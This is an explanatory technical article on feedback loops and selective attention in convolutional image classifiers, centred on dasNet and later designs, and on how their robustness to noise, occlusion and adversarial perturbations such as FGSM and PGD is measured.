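# Feedback connections and internal selective attention in convolutional networks, and robustness to noise, occlusion and adversarial perturbation

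## Feedback, attention and robustness in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which applies small filters to the output of the layer below. In the standard feedforward design, information passes through the network only once per image, from input to output. Some researchers have built variants in which later layers also send signals back to earlier ones, so the network processes the same image several times and adjusts its features between passes. Much of the interest in these variants concerns robustness, the ability to classify an image correctly even when it is noisy, partly blocked or deliberately manipulated.

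### From pixels to a label

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, or as three grids (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. A filter is a small square of weights, for example three by three. The network slides it across the image and at every position multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, which often just sets negative results to zero. The grid of responses that one filter gives across an image is a feature map. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right, for instance, produces high values wherever a bright area has a dark one to its right. The next layer applies its own filters to all of these maps together. In symbols, feature map $j$ of a layer is

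$$y_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i x_i * F_{i,j}\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the maps coming in, $F_{i,j}$ is the filter that connects map $i$ to map $j$, the star stands for the sliding multiplication and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. Between these layers, pooling layers shrink the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The last layer turns what remains into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the label.

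Stollenga, Masci and colleagues (2014) point out in *Deep Networks with Internal Selective Attention through Feedback Connections* that, after training, the network never changes its weights or filters while it classifies. Later layers also send no signals back to earlier ones. In an example from *Top-Down Networks* by Lelekas, Tomen and colleagues (2020), a response in the first layer depends on a patch three pixels wide, and a response in the last convolutional layer depends on one about 18 pixels wide. Three pixels are often too few to distinguish the edge of an ear from a speck of noise. The later layers have enough context to distinguish them, but even if the network gives "cat" a high probability, the first layer's responses to the ear and the speck do not change.

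Damage to the image also tends to disturb later layers more than early ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured how much the features of a trained 18-layer network changed, relative to the change in the pixels, when noise or fog degraded the image. The share of stable features fell from the early layers to the late ones. Feedback therefore has something to correct, but the correction has to come from the layers that the damage has disturbed most.

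### Loops and time steps

Top-down feedback carries activity from a later layer to an earlier one for use on the next pass, while lateral recurrence returns a layer's activity to that same layer. Many authors call both "recurrence", as *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* does explicitly, so a good result for a "recurrent" network is not necessarily a good result for top-down feedback.

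Skip connections carry activity forward past one or more layers within a single pass. They create no loop, so they are not feedback connections. Backpropagation, the usual training procedure, works from the last layer to the first to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, but this calculation is used only to change the weights. It plays no part when the trained network classifies a new image.

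A loop needs an order of events, because the first layer cannot use the output of the last before that output exists. Programmers therefore run the network in time steps, or rounds of updating, with the image held at the input. Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, used three convolutional layers and ten time steps. With $x$ for the image and $h_1$ and $h_3$ for the activity of the first and third layers, the first layer at step $t$ computes

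$$h_1(t) = f\big(x,\; h_1(t-1),\; h_3(t-1)\big)$$

The middle term is lateral recurrence and the last is top-down feedback. At step 1 there is no previous activity to feed back, so the network behaves like a feedforward one. From step 2 on, the calculation includes the top layer's activity from the previous step. The network outputs a label at every step, so its accuracy can change from step to step.

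A feedback loop unrolled step by step is equivalent to a much deeper feedforward network whose layers share weights. Running it for ten steps takes roughly ten times the computation of one step. Comparing a looped network with a single pass through the same layers therefore tests the effect of the extra computation along with that of the feedback.

A network described as "top-down" does not necessarily contain a feedback loop either. The networks of Lelekas and colleagues start from a small, blurred copy of the image and add finer detail in later layers, all in one forward pass. U-Net and Feature Pyramid Networks, two well-known designs for locating objects, also have a "top-down pathway" that merges coarse late maps with finer early ones on the way to the output. The coarse-to-fine networks resisted several adversarial attacks better than their conventional counterparts, but not attacks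 that shift or rotate the image. Lelekas and colleagues attribute the gain to blurring, which removes fine-grained noise, so the gain is not evidence about feedback.

### The biological motive

The idea of adding feedback loops comes largely from the brain. Primates recognise objects using the ventral stream, a chain of areas from the primary visual cortex through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, with about as many connections running backward as forward. Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012), in *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, tested whether people need feedback to recognise degraded objects. Nineteen students saw a grey-scale object for 100 milliseconds and sorted it into one of six categories, such as cannon, key or trumpet. Soft grey blobs hid a little or a lot of the object, or the experimenters cut its contrast to a quarter. On some trials a jumble of image patches,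 the mask, followed immediately. Many vision researchers hold that such a mask interrupts feedback but leaves the first forward sweep intact. For the 16 students in the final analysis, the mask did more harm when the object was heavily occluded (p = .03) or low in contrast (p < .001) than when it was clear. A computer model with excitatory feedback reproduced the pattern. Without the connections from IT back to V2 and V4, the model's response to a half-hidden object stayed incomplete. The experiment's weak point is that the mask may not work by interrupting feedback. On an older theory, which the paper also discusses, the mask's signal travels faster than the object's, catches up with it and suppresses it, with no feedback involved.

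Recordings from monkeys give evidence that depends less on masking. From 1,320 images, researchers selected 266 that two macaques recognised much better than AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network, and 149 control images on which the animals and the network did about equally well. They then recorded from 424 sites in IT cortex to find when the activity there was first sufficient to identify the object as accurately as the monkeys did. The median time was 115 milliseconds for the control images and 145 for the difficult ones, although responses to both sets began at the same time. AlexNet's features accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in the early responses and less than 20% in the late ones. Recurrent processing is the most natural explanation for the delay. But feedforward networks with more than twenty layers matched the late responses better than AlexNet did, which suggests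 that extra depth can partly substitute for recurrence. The recordings also do not distinguish top-down feedback from lateral recurrence.

### How a feedback signal acts on an early layer

Suppose that $b$ is an early layer's response to the image, $z$ the signal returned from a later layer (resized to fit) and $h$ the response that the early layer finally passes on. The simplest way to use $z$ is to multiply:

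$$h = a(z) \odot b$$

Here $a(z)$ is a set of factors computed from the feedback, and the circled dot means that each factor multiplies its own feature or location. This multiplication is called gain modulation. A factor of 2 doubles a response and a factor of 0 removes it, but a response that is already zero stays zero. Gain modulation is one way to produce internal selective attention, which changes the strength of a network's own features or locations for each image without changing its learned weights. The dasNet of Stollenga and colleagues does this with one factor for each feature map.

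The feedback can also be added to the response:

$$h = \phi(b + V * z)$$

where $V$ is a set of learned filters. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, which describes networks with bottom-up, lateral and top-down connections, uses this form. Addition can raise a response where the image itself produced none. That is useful when something covers part of an object. It is also a way of producing features that are not there.

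Greco and colleagues stack the two sets of maps and pass them through a further convolution:

$$h = \phi(W * [b, z])$$

This is similar to addition, because the convolution is linear and equals $W_b * b + W_z * z$, a sum in which the image-driven response also goes through new weights. Training determines how much each stream contributes. The additional weights make the network larger, so Greco and colleagues matched the total number of learnable weights between their networks with and without feedback.

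In predictive coding, finally, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and the prediction errors correct the representations. With $p = g(z)$ for the prediction, one simple version is

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h - p)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the response is 2.0, the prediction 1.0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the response moves to 1.9, and on later steps further towards 1.0. How well this works depends on the prediction: a wrong one pulls a correct response away from the image. Wyatte and colleagues doubt that the brain works this way, since a degraded object should then cause large errors and strong activity, whereas neurons respond more weakly to occluded and low-contrast objects. Their objection does not settle whether the method is useful in an artificial network.

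### Noise, clutter and occlusion

A corruption is a change to an image made without regard to the network, such as random noise or blur. To test noise, experimenters usually add a random number to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and plot accuracy as $\sigma$ grows. Greco and colleagues draw new noise at each time step, so a looped network, or any other network with memory, can average the noise out over the steps. It could not do this with a single noisy photograph, because the noise would be the same at every step.

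Clutter means other objects, or fragments of them, around the target. Occlusion means that something else covers part of the target. The two call for different remedies because clutter adds evidence that the network has to suppress, while occlusion removes evidence. Tests vary the number of distracting pieces or the share of the object hidden. Results also depend on whether the occluder is a blank patch or has edges of its own that the filters will respond to.

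*Deep Feedback Models* (2025) reports that a feedback network reached 41.83% accuracy on clean photographs from ImageNet, a large collection widely used to train and test classifiers, compared with 36.31% for a feedforward baseline. At the highest noise level, the figures were 27.80% and 26.04%. The feedback network was more accurate throughout, but it lost 14.0 percentage points to the noise, while the baseline lost 10.3. On these numbers, its advantage is more in general accuracy than in resistance to noise.

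### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out to make such tests comparable. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, in the four groups of noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity. They also released CIFAR-10-C, which does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Networks should not train on the corruptions in the test. Since some corruptions are much harder than others, the score for each one is relative to AlexNet:

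$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer feedforward network, had an mCE of 76.7. But it also made fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error in the numerator and denominator to measure how much corruption increases the error. By that measure, there was almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

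In more recent results, Yang and colleagues list the same 76.7 for ResNet-50 with ordinary training, but 66.5 with a modern training recipe. ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, reaches 53.6. The ten-point difference between the ResNet-50 scores is large for an unchanged architecture, and a similar gain in a feedback network with its own training recipe could also come from the recipe. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends the metric to 49 corruptions for models that process both images and text. It uses a different reference model, so its scores cannot be compared with those on ImageNet-C.

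*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is a benchmark of handwritten digits with 15 corruptions selected from 31 candidates. The corruptions include shifts, stripes and zigzag lines as well as noise and blur. A simple convolutional network that classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly averaged 91.2% on the benchmark.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, limited in size by a bound ε, that an attacker computes to make a network err. The bound commonly applies to the largest change in any one pixel (the L∞ norm) or to the overall length of the change (L2). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why tiny changes suffice. If a unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and every input moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR image,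 which has 3,072 values, an ε of 0.01 and an $m$ of 0.1 shift the sum by about 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) puts this into practice in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The loss $J$ grows as the output of a network with weights $\theta$ moves away from the true label $y$. Its gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss. With ε at 0.1, FGSM raised the error rate of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 87%.

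One step is a crude search, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

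where $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the image back inside the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. Here $t$ counts the attacker's steps, not the time steps of a looped network. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points. Robustness to FGSM alone is weak evidence, since PGD may find an image that the single step missed.

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which require the network's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the image on one network and uses it against another, so the target's weights aren't needed. Gradient-free attacks use only the target's outputs in response to queries. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) calls these "zero order" attacks. Transfer and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker than a white-box attack that works properly, so if they succeed where PGD fails, something was probably wrong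 with the gradients.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly generates new adversarial images against the current network and trains it on them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this cut the error rate on handwritten digits under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Why robustness to one kind of damage need not carry over

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average probability of a correct label over many images and corruptions. Adversarial robustness depends on the worst result that any permitted change can produce. A network can do well on average even if a small, well-chosen change to almost any image would make it fail. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random changes of plus or minus ε to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images.

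Conversely, adversarial training can make a network less robust to common corruptions. Mu and Gilmer tested three adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C and found that they made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the plain network. One fell to 10% accuracy on brightened digits, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because adversarial training on these nearly black-and-white images encourages the network to threshold each pixel at mid-grey, which removes small perturbations but also erases the digit when the whole image is brightened. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10-C, so its effect on robustness to corruptions depends on the images as well as the method.

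Training on some corruptions does little to protect a network even against other corruptions. When Mu and Gilmer trained a network on 30 of their 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87%, but accuracy on striped digits fell from 91% to 75%. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, found something similar when they added noise inside a network and patterned it on the disturbance that a given image change causes. Noise patterned on one natural change helped little against others, whereas noise patterned on one adversarial attack could also help against other attacks.

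*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) includes tests of looping in RAFT, a network that estimates motion in video by refining its answer over repeated steps. More steps made RAFT more robust to white-box PGD and several kinds of noise, but more vulnerable to fog and jittery motion. They made no difference under gradient-free and transfer attacks. Gradient obfuscation, in which a defence looks strong only because its gradients don't lead the attacker to effective perturbations, could produce the same difference between white-box and other attacks.

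## dasNet, a network that reweights its own filters

The Deep Attention Selective Network, or dasNet, adds a feedback loop to a trained convolutional network. Stollenga and colleagues built it in 2014 at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, taking the idea from how people deal with difficult images. An expert on birds recognises most species at a glance but may need longer to distinguish two very similar ones, presumably because the brain goes over the image several times and extracts different information each time. DasNet also processes each image several times, strengthening some of its feature maps and weakening others between passes.

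### The frozen network and its multipliers

dasNet starts from a Maxout network, one of the most accurate types of image classifier at the time. A maxout layer groups several maps together and keeps only the largest value in each group at every position. If two maps in a group have responses of 0.8 and 0.5 at some position, the layer passes on the 0.8. Stollenga and colleagues used three convolutional maxout layers, followed by a fully connected maxout layer and an output layer that produces the class probabilities. They trained this network on labelled images in the usual way and then kept its weights fixed.

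Their one change to the network is a multiplier for each feature map:

$$y_j^{\ell} = a_j^{\ell} \sum_i \phi\big(x_i * F_{i,j}^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $j$ the map and $a_j^{\ell}$ its multiplier. The rest is the usual feature map calculation, except that it applies the nonlinear function $\phi$ before summing. When all the multipliers are 1, the network behaves exactly as it would without them.

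The multiplication comes before the maxout comparison, so it can change which map's response reaches the next layer. In the example above, multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 turn the responses into 0.4 and 0.75, so the next layer receives the second map's response, which the first pass discarded.

### How the policy sets the multipliers

A separate one-layer network, the policy, calculates the multipliers. After each pass it receives the average value of every map from the maxout layers, the activations of the penultimate layer and the class probabilities. Together these make a list $o$ of close to a thousand numbers. The policy multiplies the list by a matrix of weights $\theta$, which gives one score per feature map, and converts the scores into multipliers:

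$$a = \dim(A)\cdot \text{softmax}(\theta o)$$

The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying the results by $\dim(A)$, the number of multipliers, makes them average 1, which keeps the overall level of activity roughly stable.

Suppose there are only four maps, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, and their sum is 5.09. Dividing each by the sum and multiplying by four gives multipliers of about 2.14, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.29. The two middle maps lose about a fifth of their strength even though their scores are zero, because the multipliers must average 1 and the first map's is well above that. In dasNet a single softmax covers all the layers, so strengthening a map in the third layer may weaken maps in the first. The policy can't remove a map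 entirely, because no multiplier ever reaches zero.

All the multipliers are 1 on the first pass. The policy then calculates a new set for each later pass, and the last pass determines the label. Only the multipliers carry information from one pass to the next.

Stollenga and colleagues describe these connections as both top-down and bottom-up. The class probabilities affect the first layer's multipliers (top-down), and the first layer's averages affect the multipliers of later layers (bottom-up). The experiments did not separate the two, so they don't show how much of dasNet's gain comes from the top-down part.

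### Training a million weights by evolution

With close to a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the policy has about a million weights. Backpropagation would have to work back through every pass, because the multipliers on one pass affect the observations that determine the next set, and this would require keeping the activations of all the passes in memory. Stollenga and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that this was infeasible. They also thought the policy had too many weights for standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to the rewards it receives, to be practical.

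They therefore used an evolution strategy, which needs only a final score for each policy it tries. Their version, Separable Natural Evolution Strategies (SNES), keeps a bell curve for every weight, with a mean $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$. In each generation it draws 50 complete policies at random from these curves and runs each of them on a batch of training images. It then ranks the policies by their scores and shifts the curves towards the better ones. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) gives the rule for each weight as

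$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta_\mu\,\sigma \sum_k u_k s_k \qquad\quad \sigma \leftarrow \sigma\,\exp\Big(\frac{\eta_\sigma}{2}\sum_k u_k\,(s_k^2 - 1)\Big)$$

where $s_k$ is the distance of policy $k$'s value from the mean, measured in widths, and $u_k$ is larger for policies that rank higher. The two $\eta$ are learning rates. If policies with a high value for some weight tend to do well, the mean for that weight rises. If the best policies lie more than one width from the mean, the curve widens and the search covers more ground, and if they lie close to it, the curve narrows.

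"Separable" means that each weight has its own curve, independent of the others. The full method also tracks how each pair of weights should vary together, which takes $d(d+1)/2$ numbers for $d$ weights, or about 500 billion for a million weights. Fifty policies per generation are far too few to estimate that many numbers. SNES needs only a million widths, but it can't adapt its search to weights that work well only in combination.

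The score depends on the probability $v_d$ that the network gives to the correct class $d$ after the final pass:

$$L = -\lambda \log v_d$$

The factor $\lambda$ is 1 if the network's label is wrong and 0.005 if it is right, so at the same probability an error counts 200 times as much. For example, an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.45, just behind another class at 0.46, has a loss of 0.80. If the policy raises the correct class to 0.46 and into first place, the loss drops to 0.004. Correcting a near miss therefore reduces the loss far more than making a correct answer more confident. The loss also discourages the policy from changing correct labels, since any that it makes wrong are weighted as full errors.

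Stollenga and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which they found sped up the search and reduced overfitting. Training the policy took about four days on one consumer graphics card, not counting the time to train the Maxout network.

A million weights was a very large number for an evolution strategy in 2014. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a related method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters, with only 30 candidates per generation. They contrast this with earlier work that used 10,000 or more candidates on much smaller networks, though dasNet had used only 50.

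### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Stollenga and colleagues tested dasNet on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small colour photographs in 100 classes. After some experiments, they fixed the number of passes at five. They could also have continued until the answer settled, but the processing time would then have varied between images, which is a drawback in real-time applications. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

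| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout, original published figures | 9.38% | 38.57% |
| Maxout, retrained for dasNet | 9.61% | 34.54% |
| dasNet | 9.22% | 33.78% |
| Network in Network | 10.41% | 35.68% |
| Network in Network, with data augmentation | 8.81% | – |

The fair comparison is with the retrained Maxout network, because dasNet contains it. Feedback lowered the error by 0.39 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which are relative reductions of 4.1% and 2.2%. Stollenga and colleagues report a 6% relative improvement over the unmodified network in the text of both their July 2014 preprint and the version published at NeurIPS, but no comparison between dasNet and Maxout in the table gives that figure. With the original Maxout results, the relative reductions would be 1.7% and 12.4%.

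Each test set has 10,000 images, so the gains amount to 39 and 76 more correct labels. Whether chance could explain them depends on how many errors dasNet corrected and how many new ones it made. The CIFAR-10 improvement is real if dasNet corrected 39 errors and made no new ones, but it could easily be luck if dasNet corrected 400 and made 361. The paper reports only the totals, with no measure of how much they vary between training runs.

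Training made a larger difference than feedback on CIFAR-100. The retrained Maxout network had an error rate four percentage points lower than the original one, over five times the gain from the feedback loop. In the published version, Stollenga and colleagues claim the best result so far only among networks trained without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), because Network in Network, another convolutional design of the time, did better with augmentation. But they also write that they trained their own Maxout network with data augmentation, so the comparison may not be like for like.

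Because the Maxout network is frozen, the first pass is identical to the baseline, so any later change in the label must come from the loop and its policy, not from better filters. However, the loop also adds a million weights and takes about five times the computation, and the paper doesn't compare dasNet with a single-pass network given similar resources.

### Inside the loop

The paper follows one photograph of a cat through the five passes. dasNet classified it as a dog on the first pass. On the second, the probability of "cat" rose sharply and overtook that of "dog", then fell slightly over the remaining passes. In the first layer, some maps responded more to the surroundings and others less to the eyes. Nearly all the maps in the second layer became stronger, while the third layer showed a complicated mix of increases and decreases.

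One reviewer asked why an entire layer should become stronger and whether this affected the label at all. The network's equations suggest that it did not, provided that $\phi$ only sets negative values to zero and the layers have no constant terms. Multiplying a whole layer by 1.5 then multiplies every final class score by 1.5, which makes the network more confident but keeps the classes in the same order. The change from dog to cat must then have come from differences between maps. The reviewer also objected that dasNet was a black box, and Stollenga and colleagues agreed that the figure does not make clear what the policy had learned.

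Small two-layer versions of dasNet were trained on CIFAR-100 with different numbers of passes, then each was run for up to nine. Accuracy peaked at the number of passes used in training, then declined a little and remained stable. It ranged only from 44.0% to 45.2%, so the loop added about one percentage point at most. The peak suggests that the policy learns a routine of fixed length. If so, running extra passes on difficult images, one of the main attractions of a loop, would probably not help.

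Stollenga and colleagues also tried to classify images from the final multipliers alone, using a dasNet trained for two steps. A vote among the 15 examples with the most similar multipliers was correct for 40.70% of images, and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, for 45.74%. This is about as accurate as the small dasNet itself, and they concluded in the preprint that the network uses its multipliers purposefully. The test is too easy to support that conclusion, because the policy calculates the multipliers from the class probabilities and the penultimate layer, and even a random matrix $\theta$ would pass on much of the information about the class. A comparison with random policies would have shown how much the training contributed.

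### No tests of robustness, and no choice of place

In these experiments, Stollenga and colleagues used only ordinary test images, without added noise, occlusion or adversarial perturbations, and ImageNet was beyond their hardware. They were interested in pairs of classes that share many features, such as cats and dogs, and success there may not carry over to damaged images. When a clear photograph is ambiguous, the averages and probabilities that the policy receives still measure its contents accurately. Noise distorts these measurements, and a policy trained only on clean images has not learned to correct for that. The policy is just a matrix and a softmax, so an attacker with access to the weights could calculate gradients through all five passes and disrupt the policy along with the rest of the network.

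Another limitation is that each multiplier applies to a whole map. If a cat is lying next to a striped cushion and the same map responds to the stripes of both, the policy can strengthen or weaken both responses, but it cannot favour the cat's. It also lacks the information to do so, because it receives the map's average response, which can be the same for a strong response in one corner and a weak response everywhere. DasNet is therefore poorly equipped for clutter that shares features with the target. It is also poorly equipped for occlusion, because the missing responses may be zero and a multiplier leaves them at zero.

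The maps in one layer are strong in different places, so changing their relative weights changes the input to the next layer more in some places than in others. This explains how individual positions in the cat's third-layer maps could rise or fall separately. But this variation is a side effect, and the policy cannot select a region to change.

Stollenga and colleagues named spatial focus as a next step. *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention* (2025) describes a 2015 network by Cao and colleagues in which feedback acts on individual hidden neurons. Each neuron in a feature map corresponds to one position, so this network can strengthen the relevant part of an image and suppress the rest. S3TA, a later network with top-down attention, also selects locations.

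### Later networks with similar multipliers

Konkle and Alvarez (2023), in *Cognitive Steering in Deep Neural Networks via Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Connections*, cite dasNet as an earlier network that could correct its own misclassifications over repeated steps. They kept the multiplication but replaced the evolutionary search with ordinary gradient training. With $b$ for an early layer's response and $F$ for the feedback signal, their rule is

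$$h = b + b \odot F$$

so an $F$ of 0.5 strengthens a response by half and an $F$ of −0.5 halves it. A learned set of weights determines which late features strengthen or weaken which early ones. There is no softmax, so the multipliers don't have to average 1. Feedback from a convolutional layer can also differ from place to place, whereas feedback from the output layer is the same across the whole map.

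Konkle and Alvarez added these connections to AlexNet and trained the whole network on ImageNet, with a loss that averaged the errors of the first and second passes. Training took less than eight hours on four graphics processors, so the memory problem that had led to SNES was no longer an obstacle, at least for two passes. All three versions were more accurate than an AlexNet trained in the same way, and more accurate after feedback than before it. Their accuracy levelled off on further passes, whereas dasNet's had declined. They also resisted FGSM better, although a one-step attack is a weak test. Konkle and Alvarez point out that the extra weights could explain the higher accuracy. Even the first pass was slightly better than AlexNet, which suggests that part of the benefit came from training the filters together with the feedback, which dasNet could not do because its filters were frozen.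 These networks were mainly meant to direct attention to a named target.

*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), which does not cite dasNet, describes a small block that reweights maps according to their averages in a single pass, without a loop. The block averages each map in a layer and feeds the averages through two small fully connected layers to get a score for each map. It then passes each score through a sigmoid function, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and multiplies the map by that value before the next layer receives it. The block uses a sigmoid so that several maps can be emphasized at once, whereas a softmax would make them compete.

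These blocks lowered the ImageNet error of ResNet-50 from 23.30% to 22.28%, a relative reduction of 4.4%, and added 0.26% to its computation. A control version with the same number of extra weights but no averaging reached 22.93%, so most of the gain depended on information from the whole image. dasNet achieved about the same relative reduction on CIFAR-10 with five passes. The networks and images are too different for a direct comparison, but much of dasNet's gain could have come from the reweighting itself rather than the repeated passes.

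A single-pass block, however, cannot use a class prediction to adjust the early layers, because the network computes those layers before it makes a prediction. In the Squeeze-and-Excitation networks, the early multipliers were nearly the same for goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs, and clear differences appeared only in later layers. Early features may be equally useful for all classes, in which case feedback to them would help little, or the early blocks may lack the information needed to treat the classes differently.

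GaterNet, described in *You Look Twice* (2018), gets around the missing information by using a second network. This network processes the image and produces a 0 or a 1 for every filter in the main network, which then skips the filters marked 0. Even the earliest filters can therefore depend on an analysis of the whole image, although the main network's later layers send no signals back.

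## Telling the network what to look for, and the false alarms that follow

dasNet calculates its multipliers from its own responses to the image. The multipliers can also come from a target that someone names in advance, such as "cat". Psychologists call this goal-directed attention. Luo, Roads and Love (2021), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compare it to looking for car keys in a kitchen. Attending to small, metallic things helps to find the keys, but makes it easier to mistake a stray fork for them. In a network this requires no loop, because the target is available before the image and a single pass is enough.

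### One weight per filter

Luo and colleagues started from VGG-16, a feedforward network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They inserted an attention layer after the fourth of its five convolutional blocks, with 512 weights, one for each feature map. Each weight multiplies its whole map, starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero. Unlike dasNet's multipliers, a weight can reach zero, which removes the map.

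Training changes only these 512 weights, and the network still chooses among all 1,000 classes. The loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = \begin{cases}\alpha\, CE_i & \text{if the image shows the target}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\alpha}{N-1}\, CE_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $CE_i$ is the usual classification loss, $N$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ sets the strength of attention. At an $\alpha$ of 0.001 every class counts equally, so there is no target. This is the control, and because it also has a trained attention layer, comparisons with it show the effect of the target and not of the extra weights. At 0.002 a cat image counts about twice as much as any other. At 0.5 it counts 999 times as much, which makes the cats as important as all the other classes together. At 0.999 the other classes hardly matter, and at 1 the network has no reason not to call everything a cat.

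Luo and colleagues trained a separate set of weights for each of 200 target classes at each of these five strengths. They demonstrated the effect with a puzzle photograph of a dalmatian that many people cannot make out until someone tells them what it shows. VGG-16's top prediction was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5%. With the dalmatian weights, it was "dalmatian", with 55%. But a network tuned to dalmatians might also classify a photograph without a dog as a dalmatian.

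### Sensitivity and bias

A report of the target is a hit if the target is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Signal detection theory uses the rates of hits and false alarms to separate how well an observer distinguishes the two cases from how readily it says "yes". The theory assumes that every image produces some evidence for the target, and that the observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, one for images with the target and one for images without it.

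Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in widths. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower $c$ means a stronger bias towards "yes". With $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\quad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a share of a bell curve into a position on it: $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ about −1. Suppose that someone tests a network on 100 images with a cat and 100 without, then tries two ways of directing its attention to cats:

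| Invented example | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Method A | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Method B | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Both methods find 15 more cats, so the hit rate alone does not distinguish them. Method A finds them only by lowering the threshold, and the share of correct answers falls from 69% to 67%. That share rises to 84% with Method B, which separates cats from other things better.

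### Ordinary, blended and naturally adversarial photographs

Luo and colleagues tested each network on equal numbers of images with and without its target, and counted only the network's top label. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs, blends that average the pixels of two photographs, and "natural adversarial" images. The natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that mislead networks, such as one of a dragonfly that a network confidently labelled a banana. Because these photographs are unaltered, the results don't apply to attacks that compute a perturbation, such as FGSM or PGD.

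Hits and false alarms both rose as attention became stronger on the ordinary photographs, the blends and the natural adversarial images. Without attention, the hit rate was much lower on the blends than on the ordinary photographs. Sensitivity peaked at $\alpha = 0.5$ on all three sets and then declined, while the criterion kept falling. Moderate attention therefore resembled a mixture of methods A and B, while very strong attention mostly made the network more ready to say "yes".

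The best strength also depends on the scoring. In the preprint of the same paper, Luo, Roads and Love (2020) counted the target as reported whenever it was among the network's five most likely labels. By that measure, sensitivity on the natural adversarial images peaked at a strength of 0.999 instead of 0.5.

The sensitivity figures for ordinary photographs are less certain than they look. ImageNet has about 50 test images per class, so each network was tested on only about 50 photographs without its target. A network with 1,000 classes gives any particular wrong label to fewer than one image in a thousand on average, so without attention it would usually make no false alarms. Because $z(0)$ is minus infinity, a small positive rate has to replace the zero when sensitivity is calculated. With only 50 photographs, a rise in false alarms from one in 5,000 to one in 200 would usually go unnoticed,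 and a lower threshold could then look like better sensitivity.

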